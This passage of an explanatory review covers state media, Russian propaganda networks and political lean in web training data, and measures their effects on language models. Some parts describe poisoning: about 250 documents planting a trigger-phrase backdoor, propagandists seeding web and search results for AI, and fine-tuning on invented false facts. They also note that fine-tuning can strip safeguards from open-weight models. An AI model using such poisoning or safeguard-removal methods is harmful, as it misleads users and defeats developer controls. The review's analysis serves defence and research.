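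### Why filters keep official prose

Most filters don't distinguish a newspaper article that follows a government script from any other newspaper article. It has complete sentences, contains no swear words and is clearly in Chinese, so language detectors and heuristic filters are unlikely to remove it. Quality classifiers and perplexity filters tend to favour formal, edited writing, which includes official prose. The rebuilt GPT-3 filter that Gururangan and colleagues tested gave reliable and unreliable news outlets similar scores.

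Deduplication doesn't solve the problem either, because it only removes pages that are nearly the same. The web page and the article in the example above share 100 of their 1,150 different runs, or less than 9%, so the software would keep both.

Blocking official websites would remove little official text from the training data. Waight and colleagues found that only 12.2% of the matched documents came from known Chinese government or news sites, though their list of sites was probably incomplete. The site with the most matches, which belongs to the Communist Party's Beijing committee, supplied 4,059 of the 3.1 million matched documents. The top ten also includes the sites of a biotech company and a machinery maker. A developer who wanted to remove official text would have to filter by wording, which would also remove pages that quote the text to criticize it.

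Filters could increase the share of official text. As an invented example, suppose 24 of 100 pages about a party meeting contain official wording, and a filter keeps 90% of those but only half of the others, which include messy forum posts. About 22 of the official pages and 38 of the others would remain, so the official share would rise from 24% to 36%. The researchers searched only the cleaned dataset, so they could not tell whether cleaning raised or lowered the official share.

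### State media in other languages

*The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, published in October 2026, extends the study of state media beyond China with WorldStateMedia, a collection of 118 million articles in 114 languages. Researchers built it by listing the websites of 640 state media outlets and extracting their pages from FineWeb and FineWeb2. They define state media broadly enough to include the BBC, and use the State Media Monitor database to separate editorially independent outlets from those under government control.

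| Language | Share of pages from state media | Part of that share from controlled outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Turkmen | 8.3% | 62.8% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% |
| Serbian in Latin script | 7.0% | 95.5% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0% |
| Arabic | 5.3% | 83.3% |
| Russian | 1.0% | 94.0% |
| Chinese | 0.2% | 74.8% |

The rest of the Uyghur state media pages come from outlets that the database does not label, so controlled outlets supply at least 10% of all Uyghur pages. FineWeb2 has only 166,000 Uyghur pages, so a few outlets can easily supply a large share. In Norwegian and Māori, independent public broadcasters supply much of the text, so a high state media share is not always a sign of government control.

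The 0.2% for Chinese is lower than the 1.64% in CulturaX because WorldStateMedia contains only pages on the outlets' own websites, while the CulturaX search also found official wording elsewhere. If Waight and colleagues had counted only matches on known government and news sites, their figure would also have been about 0.2%. The shares in the table may therefore greatly understate how far state-written text has spread in other countries with similar media systems.

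Controlled outlets' share of English state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. Over the same period, state media as a whole fell from 0.36% to 0.19% of all English pages. Controlled outlets rose from about 0.14% to 0.18% of all English pages, while independent ones fell from about 0.22% to 0.01%. The sharpest change came after mid-2024, and the researchers attribute it to publishers blocking web crawlers. The figures depend on how the database classifies outlets. In 2025, it moved the US government's international broadcasters, including Voice of America, to the controlled group, and the researchers applied the 2025 labels to every year. With the 2022 labels, controlled outlets' share rises from 33% to 82%.

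FineWeb contains many copies of these articles because its builders removed duplicates only within each snapshot. The 79 million English articles in WorldStateMedia come from 21 million web addresses. Training a model on all of FineWeb would include the average article almost four times, sometimes with small changes to the page.

### Official phrases that commercial models can complete

Outsiders can search CulturaX but not the training text of GPT-4o or Claude, so in their second study Waight and colleagues tested whether such models had memorised official text. They selected 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were especially typical of the state articles, gave each model the first ten words and compared its continuation with the real one. They counted a continuation as memorised if the number of character changes needed to match the real ending was less than 40% of the length of the longer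 text.

The five models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, completed between 3% and almost 10% of the official phrases. A party slogan about the "Four Consciousnesses" and the "Four Confidences" was among those a model reproduced exactly. The researchers also tested common phrases from other Chinese web pages, many of them standard notices, such as a website's statement that it does not endorse the articles it republishes. The models completed the official phrases at least as often as these common phrases.

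Official phrases might simply be more predictable. To check, the researchers looked up how each opening continues in a sample of 9.5 million web documents and calculated its entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of cases in which continuation i follows the opening. Entropy is zero with only one continuation and rises as the continuations become more varied. The median entropy was 0.836 for official phrases and 0.002 for the others, so the official phrases were harder to guess.

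The researchers also tried three-sentence passages from 6,499 articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day. The five models produced 50 near-copies, 26 of them from Claude 3 Opus. Some of these are weak evidence. Xi's telegrams of condolence use almost the same wording after every disaster, so a model could complete one by imitating another. Other passages are more specific, such as a report on China's interest-rate cut of May 2015, which three models continued correctly, including the new rates of 5.1% and 2.25%.

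These results make it very likely that the companies trained on official Chinese text. They don't show that the text came from Common Crawl, because the companies' own crawlers could have collected it from thousands of other pages. They also don't show any effect on a model's opinions, since a model can complete a slogan and still criticise the party.

### Training one model on three kinds of Chinese text

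The third study tests that effect directly. The researchers took Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters and very little Chinese in its original training text, and continued its pretraining in three separate runs. Each run used up to 64,000 documents of one kind:

- news articles that followed government scripts
- other articles from state-controlled newspapers, matched to the scripted ones by broad topic, year and length
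- ordinary Chinese pages from CulturaX that had little or no wording in common with the state articles, matched by length

All versions, including one without the extra Chinese text, then received the same short post-training, mostly in English. For each of 144 questions about China, GPT-4o compared each version's answer with the answer from the version without the extra text and chose the one more favourable to China. If the extra text had no effect, each version would win about half of the comparisons.

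After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer to nearly 80% of the questions when asked in Chinese. The other two kinds of text also made its answers more favourable, but less so. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the version without extra text and the version trained on ordinary pages both said yes. The version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democracy.

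Single answers can mislead, however. When asked about local elections, the version trained on ordinary pages called them fair and wrongly described China's electoral system as multi-party, while the version trained on unscripted state news mentioned several problems. The 80% figure measures how often an answer was more favourable, not by how much. With 144 questions, its margin of error is about 6.5 percentage points.

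The effect spread to other languages. It was strongest in traditional Chinese and Japanese, which share many characters with the simplified Chinese of the training text, and weaker in Korean. Answers in English also became somewhat more favourable. Answers about other countries changed much less, so the training had not simply made the model more positive about every government.

Because all three runs started from the same model, the differences between them must come from the text. The researchers got similar results with Llama 3.1 and with a setting that restricted how much training could change the model. The effect weakened when they translated the post-training examples into Chinese.

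One of Nature's anonymous referees raised the serious objection that the experiment is unlike commercial training, in which official text is a small part of a varied mix. In CulturaX, about one Chinese document in 61 matched a state article, and about one in four did for the most affected subject, whereas every document in the experiment's first run was a scripted article. The model was also trained on these articles last, and models tend to retain recent text better. However, 6,400 examples contain at most 3.3 million tokens, which is very little for pretraining, and commercial models are trained on far more official text than that if their data resembles CulturaX. Waight and colleagues accept that they don't know how closely the experiment resembles commercial training, and describe it as showing a plausible mechanism.

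### The same question in Chinese and English

If official text has a similar effect on commercial models, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. The fourth study tested this with GPT-3.5. Nine research assistants fluent in Chinese compared pairs of answers, one to a question in Chinese and one to the same question in English. The researchers translated one answer in each pair so that both were in the same language, and the assistants didn't know which was the original. On average, 75.3% of them chose the answer to the Chinese question as more favourable to China. For questions about other countries and their leaders, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

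The researchers then used language models as judges so that they could test more questions and more models.

| Model | Questions about China with a more favourable answer in Chinese |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.2% |

The results barely changed when corrected with a sample of human judgements. For both companies, the more capable model had the larger gap. Several models also described Russia and North Korea more favourably when answering in Chinese, but there was no clear pattern for the United States or Britain.

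The fifth study used questions that people had really asked instead of the researchers' own. These were 822 prompts that mentioned Xi or the Communist Party from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 questions from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. The answers were again more favourable in Chinese.

This makes ordinary users more likely to see the difference, but few of them may ask about such things. The researchers estimate that 1.7% of the Chinese conversations in WildChat are about Chinese politics. Users wanted ChatGPT to write something, such as a school essay, in about half of those conversations, and asked for information or an opinion in only 30%. WildChat's users got free access in return for sharing their conversations, so they may not be typical.

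### Press freedom in 37 countries

The sixth study applied the same method to 37 other countries. Each is home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language worldwide, so its media probably supply much of the text in that language. The researchers asked four models 4,941 questions about these countries, their institutions and their leaders, in both the national language and English. They compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' World Press Freedom Index.

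For countries with little press freedom, such as Turkmenistan and Vietnam, answers about the government tended to be more favourable in the national language than in English. For countries with the freest press, the national-language answers were about as favourable as the English ones or less so. The pattern mostly held when the researchers used Spanish or Chinese for comparison, or other measures of media freedom. It largely disappeared when they asked about the United States and China in each country's language, so the languages of countries with little press freedom don't simply produce more favourable answers about every government.

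This is a correlation across a small number of countries that differ in many ways. For example, the six with the most press freedom are all Nordic or Baltic, so their shared political culture could explain part of the result. The published checks also don't adjust for how much web text each language has.

A separate test suggests that official text other than news can have a similar effect. The researchers asked three models, in 56 languages, at what age a child should receive various vaccine doses. The models gave the US schedule between 65% and 78% of the time, partly because many countries use the same timing. Where a country's schedule differed from the US one, GPT-4o was more likely to give the country's own official advice if the country had a larger share of the language's speakers. The estimated rate was 8% for a country with 60% of the speakers and still only 17% for one with 98%.

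### Other explanations for the language gap

The argument depends on combining three results: official text is common in an open dataset, it can change an open model, and commercial models trained on some of it answer as one would expect if it had changed them too. Nobody has trained a commercial model without the official text to see whether the gap disappears. Waight and colleagues say that no single piece of evidence is decisive, but that state control best explains all six studies taken together. There are at least three other possible explanations.

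People who write in Chinese may be more favourable to China than people who write in English. The Llama experiment partly supports this, since even ordinary Chinese pages made the model's answers more favourable. But scripted articles had a stronger effect than other state-controlled news on similar topics, so language alone can't explain everything. Patriotism also doesn't explain why answers in Swedish or Norwegian are no more favourable to Sweden or Norway than answers in English. It could still contribute if people in less free countries are more patriotic, or are afraid to criticise their governments online. That fear would also result from state control, though not from state-written news.

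Post-training is a second possibility. Developers probably put more work into English answers than into Chinese or Turkmen ones, and a model may have learned to discuss governments critically mainly in English. The weaker effect after Chinese post-training suggests that post-training matters. Waight and colleagues reply that companies could remove the gap with more training, or by translating questions behind the scenes, but say this would only hide a symptom of the influence. The warning is fair, but it doesn't show how much of the present gap comes from the training text.

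Developers also train models to be cautious about politics. If a model is more evasive in Chinese, a judge may prefer its bland answer to a critical one in English. The researchers removed 37 outright refusals from the test with real users' questions, but polite, vague answers would remain. Caution can also hide a difference. In the test of 37 countries, the pattern was much weaker for questions about leaders than for other questions, especially with Claude, and the researchers attribute this to Claude's reluctance to judge politicians.

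DeepSeek-R1, whose developer is subject to Chinese regulation, gave more pro-China answers than GPT-4o to 99% of the questions. Whatever influence official text has on GPT-4o, the model is still far more critical of China than DeepSeek-R1.

The commercial models tested in the Nature article date from 2024 or earlier, except for DeepSeek-R1, which came out in January 2025. Waight and colleagues report that they replicated the memorisation test, the comparison of Chinese and English answers and the 37-country test with the newest models available at publication, and they present this replication on their project website. The replication makes it less likely that the findings apply only to old models, but it doesn't rule out the other explanations, because the newer models' training data is just as secret.

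### State media in search results

A chatbot can also repeat state media it finds in a live search, even if its training text contained none. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* reports an experiment in which four models had to choose which country each of 251 disputed territories, such as Crimea, belongs to. The researchers gave each model relevant articles, sometimes only from the state media of the country whose language the question was in, and sometimes from all the countries that claim the territory.

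When the models had articles from only one country, their answers differed more between languages, and a country's English-language articles affected the answers more than those in its own language. Articles from all sides made the answers more consistent but did not make them agree more with Wikipedia, the researchers' measure of accuracy. The researchers tested older models, including GPT-4o, and newer products may choose and compare sources better.

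How much each government publishes also affects what a search can find. In the researchers' comparison of Russian and Ukrainian state media, controlled Russian outlets had 215,984 English articles and Ukrainian ones had 4,066. A Russian article might state that Crimea "rejoined Russia", and a Ukrainian one that Russia annexed it. Waight and colleagues believe state media's influence on models has so far been unintentional, but they expect governments to have a growing incentive to publish text with AI in mind.

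## Russian propaganda sites in Common Crawl

Some researchers believe that a pro-Russian operation called the Pravda network publishes text intended for AI systems. Common Crawl contains pages from its websites, and chatbots have cited them. It is much less certain that any model has learned the network's claims from Common Crawl.

### What the network publishes, and for whom

*Portal Kombat* (2024), a report by VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, first exposed the network. It describes at least 193 websites that only republish material from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers and government bodies. At first the sites covered places in Russia and Ukraine. The day after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, they turned to the occupied territories, and later to Western countries that support Ukraine.

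DFRLab, a research group at the US think tank Atlantic Council, has followed the network since. Its *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) lists more than 80 target countries and regions and notes that the network relies heavily on machine translation. *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025), by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reports that VIGINUM linked the sites to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. It also cites an estimate by the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, that the network publishes about 3.6 million articles a year. The nonprofit extrapolated from the number published in 48 hours and left out some of the busiest sites, so the real figure may be higher.

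Hardly any people read the sites, which is the main reason to think that the operators want to reach machines. One English site had about 955 visitors a month, compared with 14.4 million for RT, the Russian state broadcaster. According to Resilience Media, the sites have no search function and scroll unreliably. NewsGuard also quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist in Moscow, who told Russian officials in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

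There are also reasons to doubt that the network was built to influence language models. DFRLab dates its activity to 2014, long before ChatGPT. The operators optimise the sites for search engines, which people use too. NewsGuard does not say that Dougan runs the network. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence, partly to justify their budgets. They also argue that a network designed to exploit gaps in what AI can find would concentrate on obscure topics, whereas this one copies pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject. The sites may well have several purposes, and their effect on a model would be the same whatever the operators intended.

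### Forty thousand pages among billions

DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) searched Common Crawl for the network's English-language site. The archive held 37 of its pages in November 2024 and about 40,000 by November 2025. The site is easy to crawl because it provides a sitemap, a machine-readable list of its pages. DFRLab thinks the crawler had probably also started giving the site a higher priority. Links from other sites would raise its priority. DFRLab had earlier found a growing number of links to the network on Wikipedia and X, but it did not test whether these were the cause.

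The growth is striking, but 40,000 pages is still a tiny share of Common Crawl. If they were all in one snapshot of two billion pages, they would make up one page in 50,000. DFRLab seems to have counted pages across the whole archive, so the share in any one snapshot is probably smaller.

DFRLab nevertheless predicts that these pages will "almost certainly skew" models' answers about Russian foreign policy, but the effect probably depends on the question. If a training set contained two million other pages about the war in Ukraine, the network's 40,000 pages would make up about 2% of the total. But if 18 of them repeated a rumour about a minor Ukrainian official, and only two other pages mentioned it, the network would supply 90% of the pages on the subject. Deduplication would remove many copies in the same language but not the translations, which share almost no wording. The experiments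 with Llama and Chinese news showed that text in one language can also change a model's answers in another.

*The Digital Poisoners* (Brandizzi) gives a much larger figure of nearly two million documents from 2024 alone, but this is not a reliable count of propaganda. Brandizzi searched Common Crawl for 306 domains and found 880,000 documents from 2020, before the network turned to Western countries. About two thirds of all the documents were in Ukrainian or Slovak, and Ukraine and Slovakia both have well-known newspapers with "Pravda" in their names, so the search may have included ordinary journalism. In a footnote, Brandizzi classes only 2.68% of the documents as "hardcore propaganda".

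The same problem affects Brandizzi's evidence that the pages survive filtering. The high-quality part of NVIDIA's Nemotron dataset contained 30 of these documents per million, compared with two per million in the low-quality part. Brandizzi suggests that subtle propaganda is hard for the filters to detect, but if many of the documents came from real newspapers, their high ratings were correct.

### Testing whether a model has memorised an article

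DFRLab also looked for signs that a model had learned from propaganda in the archive. The researchers prompted Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base with the opening sentence of a known article and compared the model's continuation with the original. They used a base model because post-training can hide what a model has memorised.

| Material | In Common Crawl | Result with Llama |
|---|---|---|
| RT article about "biolabs", January 2023 | At least 17 captures in 2023 | Almost word for word |
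| Reliable Russian News, a site of the Russian operation Doppelgänger | Nearly 10,000 pages by the end of 2023 | Not reproduced |
| Articles on sites of the Chinese operation Glassbridge | No article text on the pages checked | Not reproduced |
| Press release for a Chinese state television documentary about the Iraq War | Release pages archived with their text | Almost word for word |

The RT article spread a false Kremlin story about US-backed biological laboratories in Ukraine. Glassbridge is a group of Chinese PR firms that distribute state media under other names. Its sites load their articles with JavaScript, which Common Crawl's crawler does not run, so the archive saved empty pages. The same sites carry press releases as ordinary HTML, which the crawler can read.

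The RT result is good evidence that Meta trained on the article, since a model is very unlikely to reproduce a long news text by chance. It is weaker evidence that the text came from Common Crawl, because Meta could have collected it elsewhere or from a site that had copied it. The press release is even weaker evidence, since companies send press releases to many websites at once.

DFRLab concludes from the failure with Reliable Russian News that a page's presence in Common Crawl does not guarantee that a model will train on it. That is true, but Meta could have trained on these pages without the model memorising them. Models are more likely to memorise a passage that appears many times in their training data. The crawler captured the RT article at least 17 times, while the 10,000 pages may include many different articles that it captured only once or twice. DFRLab does not report how many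 articles it tried from each source, so its success rate is unknown.

The test also cannot show whether models have learned from the Pravda network, because most of the network's articles are newer than Llama. Llama's training text ends in December 2023, and eleven months later the archive still held only 37 pages from the English site.

As with the Chinese slogans, a model that reproduces a text may still answer that its claims are false when asked. DFRLab does not report asking Llama directly whether the biolabs story was true.

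### Why 250 documents may not be enough to change a belief

DFRLab supports its warning with an October 2025 study by Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and the UK government's AI Security Institute. The study found that about 250 malicious documents could plant a hidden behaviour in models with up to 13 billion parameters, so 40,000 pages would seem to be more than enough.

The planted behaviour, however, was only an abnormal response to a particular trigger phrase. Ordinary text doesn't contain that phrase, so nothing else in training taught the models a different response. Similarly, there may have been no correct copy of the misread microscopy article to outweigh the error. But a huge number of pages contradict Russian propaganda about who started the war in Ukraine, so 250 documents would probably have much less effect on what a model learns about it.

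Fine-tuning, which is further training concentrated on a chosen set of texts, can change what a model treats as true. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes fine-tuning models on invented documents containing false facts. This could increase a model's belief in the facts even when the documents carried a notice that they were false. In pretraining, however, propaganda may have a much weaker effect because it makes up only a few pages among billions.

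### Learning a claim or looking it up

Most of the evidence about chatbots and the Pravda network comes from products that can search the web. When they search, the software finds pages and adds their text to the user's question, and the model writes an answer from both. A page can influence the answer an hour after publication without entering Common Crawl or changing the model. The developer can stop this by blocking the site, but blocking it won't remove a claim that the model learned in training.

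NewsGuard tested ten chatbots in early 2025 on 15 false claims that the network had spread. It used three prompts for each claim, one that asked about it neutrally, one that assumed it was true, and one written to get the chatbot to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.6% repeated the claim, 48.2% refuted it and 18.2% did neither.

Live search clearly played a part. One chatbot claimed that Ukrainian soldiers had burned an effigy of Donald Trump, and cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025. NewsGuard published its report two weeks later, too soon for a company to have trained and released a model on that article. But only 56 answers linked to the network's false stories, so at least 95 of the 151 answers that repeated a claim did not. Those chatbots may have found the claim on another site, learned it in training or accepted the premise of the question. Two of the ten chatbots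 never cite sources.

Alyukov and colleagues found a much lower rate in April 2025. They put 13 prompts to four chatbots in Britain and Switzerland, repeating each prompt four times in each country. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim. Thirty-four answers linked to the network, and four of those used the link to support a false claim.

The difference in prompts probably explains part of the gap, since two of NewsGuard's three prompt styles pushed the chatbot towards the false claim. NewsGuard did not publish separate results for each style. It counted answers as misinformation even if they repeated a claim with a warning to be cautious, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed a claim. The two tests also covered different chatbots and mostly different claims.

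Alyukov and colleagues attribute the links to "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published little. All 34 links came from prompts adapted from NewsGuard's or based on very specific stories on the network's sites. None of the 96 answers about widely debunked claims linked to the network. These results fit their explanation, but the study used only 13 prompts, and nearly all the links came from Microsoft's Copilot. Propagandists can also fill a data void on purpose, so this explanation does not rule out deliberate manipulation. The study does not show whether models learned the claims in training, because a chatbot can cite a page it has just found.

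### Later tests of chatbots

GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested data voids more directly. GDI, an organisation that studies online disinformation, built its questions from stories that had appeared on Kremlin-aligned sites but not in mainstream media. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large both repeated the claims in about 70% of their answers. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of those answers, and Mistral did so in 48%. When GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had captured the village of Volnoye, its answers ranged from saying there was no evidence to stating the capture as fact.

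The largest test, however, found little sign of Russian propaganda in chatbots' answers. In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) used software to generate 6,000 questions from Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news about Ukraine and put them to five leading models. Fewer than 10% of the answers agreed with Kremlin narratives, even when the questions came from propaganda, and the rate was lower still for questions based on ordinary news.

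| Test | Subject of the questions | Answers | Repeated or supported the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | 15 false claims, in three styles | 450 | 34% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | 13 prompts about known and obscure claims | 416 | 5% |
| GDI | Claims without mainstream coverage | 256 | About 70% |
| Greene and Shapiro | Propaganda and news about Ukraine | Nearly 90,000 | Under 10% |

The rates are not directly comparable, because GDI counts claims that the chatbot repeats and then disputes. Still, they suggest that people who ask ordinary questions will seldom get propaganda, but that the risk is much higher for those who ask about an obscure rumour. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports a rate in between, from an audit in which the think tank Demos tested five models on claims from a sanctioned Russian group. About one in six of the 3,000 answers supported or amplified the claims.

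Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies collected 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants during Latvia's 2026 election for *LLM grooming, measured* (2026). Sources owned or influenced by hostile states were cited in 34.6% of the Russian-language answers, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. These sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, so data voids cannot explain all of the citations. The answers were generally factual, so citing such a source did not usually mean repeating a falsehood.

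The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of those hostile citations. Most of the others led to openly Russian state media and institutions. The rate did not rise before the election, as it might have in a coordinated campaign, so the researchers blame the way assistants choose sources in Russian. Easier access to state media may also contribute. FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) notes that many leading newspapers in democracies use paywalls or block AI crawlers, while state media from countries such as Russia and China is free to read.

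### Filtering by subject in TildeOpen

Blocking known propaganda sites is the simplest defence, but it misses many pages that support Kremlin narratives. In *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) asked trained readers to check whether each of 2,183 search results in nine languages supported a particular Kremlin narrative. A blocklist of propaganda sites caught only 35% of the 388 supporting pages. Of those it missed, 69% were on mainstream news, government, international or fact-checking sites. More than half of the pages that the blocklist flagged did not support the narrative.

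Tilde, a Latvian language technology company, built TildeOpen, a model with 30 billion parameters for 34 European languages. Much of its training text came from filtered web datasets, including FineWeb2 and CulturaX, which are made from Common Crawl. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team first removed blacklisted sites in every language, including the Pravda network and Russian outlets banned in the EU. The team still found anti-Ukrainian propaganda in the remaining Russian text, so they also filtered that text by subject.

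The team sorted the Russian documents into 200 clusters using latent Dirichlet allocation, a method that treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of words that tend to occur together. The team then deleted every cluster whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people, about 5% of the Russian documents. The final dataset has 77.5 billion Russian tokens. If the deleted documents were of average length, the filter removed about four billion tokens.

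The team filters whole subjects because Russian law suppresses one side of the debate. Since March 2022, people in Russia have risked up to 15 years in prison for publicly opposing the war, and a law extended in December 2022 effectively bans dissent from the state's position on LGBT rights. Most Russian-language web text comes from Russia, so pages on these subjects disproportionately give the official view. A site blocklist cannot correct that, because the official view also dominates ordinary forums and local news.

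But grouping documents by vocabulary cannot separate support from criticism, because an exiled journalist's report on Russian war crimes uses many of the same words as an army press release. Deleting a cluster could remove a Russian-language advice page for gay teenagers along with attacks on them, much as C4's word list removed advice about same-sex marriage. In Tonneau and colleagues' sample, only 36% of the Russian pages supported the narrative the researchers had searched for. If TildeOpen's deleted clusters were similar, most of the deleted documents were not propaganda of that kind. The sample consists of search results, though, so the proportion in the clusters could be quite different.

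Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may remove social and cultural detail, for example from forums. They justify applying it only to Russian by saying that the other languages in their data come from countries where people can express a range of views. That is doubtful for some of these languages. In FineWeb2, government-controlled outlets supply almost 7% of the pages in Latin-script Serbian.

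Nobody has measured whether the filter works. The team did not test TildeOpen for political bias, partly because suitable tests don't exist for many of its languages. It warns that the model may still produce Russian propaganda. The team also lacked the resources to train a second model without the filter for comparison, since training the first took about 1.5 million hours of processor time. Comparing two much smaller models, one trained with the deleted documents and one without, would take less computing.

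## Whether later training removes what the web data taught

Tilde tried to remove propaganda before training TildeOpen. Developers can also leave slanted text in and rely on post-training to correct the slant. Political lean is a useful test of how well post-training does this, because researchers can measure it in the training text, the base model and the assistant.

### Political pages in open training data

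In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025, since revised), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues examined the training text of three open models, Olmo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. Olmo 3 has two pretraining sets, the broad Dolma 3 and the smaller, more strictly filtered Dolmino 3. The researchers also examined Olmo 3's post-training data, which include preference data and example answers for the model to imitate.

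The researchers took random samples of up to 500,000 documents from each dataset, leaving out code, mathematics and text in other languages. Two language models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, then labelled each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

| Dataset | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (Olmo 3) | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
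| Dolmino 3 (Olmo 3) | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb (Falcon 2) | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile (Pythia) | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| Olmo 3 example answers | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 |
| Olmo 3 preference data | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 |

All six datasets contain more left-leaning than right-leaning documents, and the imbalance is largest in the post-training data. Left-leaning documents often discuss minority rights, renewable energy or affordable housing, while right-leaning ones more often discuss taxation, Christianity or gun laws.

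The exact ratios are somewhat uncertain because the labelling models make errors. In a test on news articles, they recognised 59% of the left-leaning articles and 75% of the right-leaning ones, so they may undercount the left. They also labelled 14% of the neutral articles as political. They must mislabel neutral pages much less often on the ordinary web, since only 6% of Dolma 3 got a political label. But neutral pages outnumber political ones by about 16 to 1, so mislabelling 1% of them would account for roughly a sixth of the documents labelled political. A second test used documents from Olmo 3's training text but included no neutral ones, so it could not measure this error.

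The instructions to the labelling models were also very American. They listed "death tax" as right-leaning and "estate tax" as left-leaning, although "estate tax" is the tax's ordinary name.

As a check, Ceron and colleagues looked at which news outlets the political documents came from and again found more on the left. This is weak support, because their method classed 74 of the 94 outlets as left-leaning.

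The three models were chosen because their datasets do not overlap, to rule out shared data as the reason for a shared lean. But all three trained partly on text from Common Crawl, so the lean could still come from the archive, or from English-language writing in general.

### Comparing a model's positions with its training text

To measure the models' own positions, the researchers used 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party. One is that childcare should be free for at least three days a week. They put each statement to each model in six wordings and with 12 instructions, and sampled 30 answers for each combination, which gave 2,160 answers per statement from each model. They averaged the answers within eight policy areas, on a scale from −1 (always against) to 1 (always in favour).

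For the training text, they had another language model count the documents that support a policy (S) and oppose it (O), and calculated

stance = (S − O) / (S + O)

If 300 documents support more welfare spending and 100 oppose it, the stance is 0.5. Across the eight policy areas, the models' positions correlated strongly with the positions in their training text.

| Model | Compared with | Correlation |
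|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, base model | Dolma 3 | 0.92 |
| Olmo 3, base model | Dolmino 3 | 0.91 |
| Olmo 3 after training on example answers | Those answers | 0.96 |
| Olmo 3 after preference training | Preference data | 0.93 |
| Falcon 2 | RefinedWeb | 0.88 |
| Pythia | The Pile | 0.66 |

Pythia gave so many invalid answers that its figure is unreliable. The answers from Olmo 3's base model already favoured welfare spending, environmental protection and a liberal society, and opposed strict limits on migration. Post-training changed the strength of these positions but reversed none of them. The example answers used in post-training took a stronger stance than the pretraining text in five of the eight policy areas, so this post-training shows no sign of correcting the lean. Some of the change in strength may only reflect that base models are bad at following a questionnaire.

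These correlations do not show that the text caused the positions. The four pretraining sets correlate with each other at 0.96 on average, so a model's positions will match almost any of them. If two datasets correlate at 0.96 and a model correlates with the first at 0.92, its correlation with the second must be at least

0.96 × 0.92 − √((1 − 0.96²)(1 − 0.92²)) ≈ 0.77

even if it never trained on a word of the second. Each correlation also uses only eight points. The 95% confidence interval for Olmo 3's base model and Dolma 3 runs from 0.62 to 0.99, so the rise to 0.96 after post-training could easily be chance. The results do count against one possibility, that the lean first appears in post-training.

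*From Data to Model in Bias* (You, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined C4 on 15 political topics. It found that the text leaned left on social questions such as gender equality, LGBTQ rights and abortion, but was fairly balanced on economic ones. With enough documents, an ordinary significance test would detect even a trivial lean, so the study used equivalence tests, which check whether the average is close enough to neutral to make no practical difference.

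In the study, language models scored the documents while playing characters with different politics. *Unveiling Political Bias in C4*, a summary of the study by the company OwnYourAI, gives four characters' scores for one editorial on tax reform. Their scores for its political lean ranged from −0.2, close to the centre, to 0.6, clearly on the right. The measured lean therefore depends partly on the choice of characters.

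According to the same summary, C4's stance on the 15 topics correlates with a model's answers at 0.56 for Llama 3.2 and 0.40 for Gemma 3. With so few topics, the Gemma 3 correlation could be due to chance, and the true Llama 3.2 correlation could be anywhere from about 0.07 to 0.83. The study lists T5, PaLM and LaMDA as models trained on C4, but the summary gives no correlations for them. You and colleagues also fine-tuned models to test how bias passes from text to model. This is closer to a causal test, but it tests fine-tuning rather than pretraining.

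A better test would be to train two models that differ only in the political balance of their pretraining text, which the builders could change by choosing different sources. For example, Dodge and colleagues found that the shares of positive words in passages about "Jewish" and "Arab" differed by 7.5 percentage points in C4 as a whole, but by only 4.5 points in New York Times articles and not at all in Al Jazeera articles.

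### Removing dangerous knowledge before training

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of experiment on dangerous scientific knowledge. They were mainly concerned with open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and alter. A developer can train such a model to withhold information about biological weapons, but someone else can undo that with a little fine-tuning. The researchers therefore tested whether a model that never learned the information would be harder to misuse. For safety, they used harmless facts from related areas of biology in place of the dangerous information.

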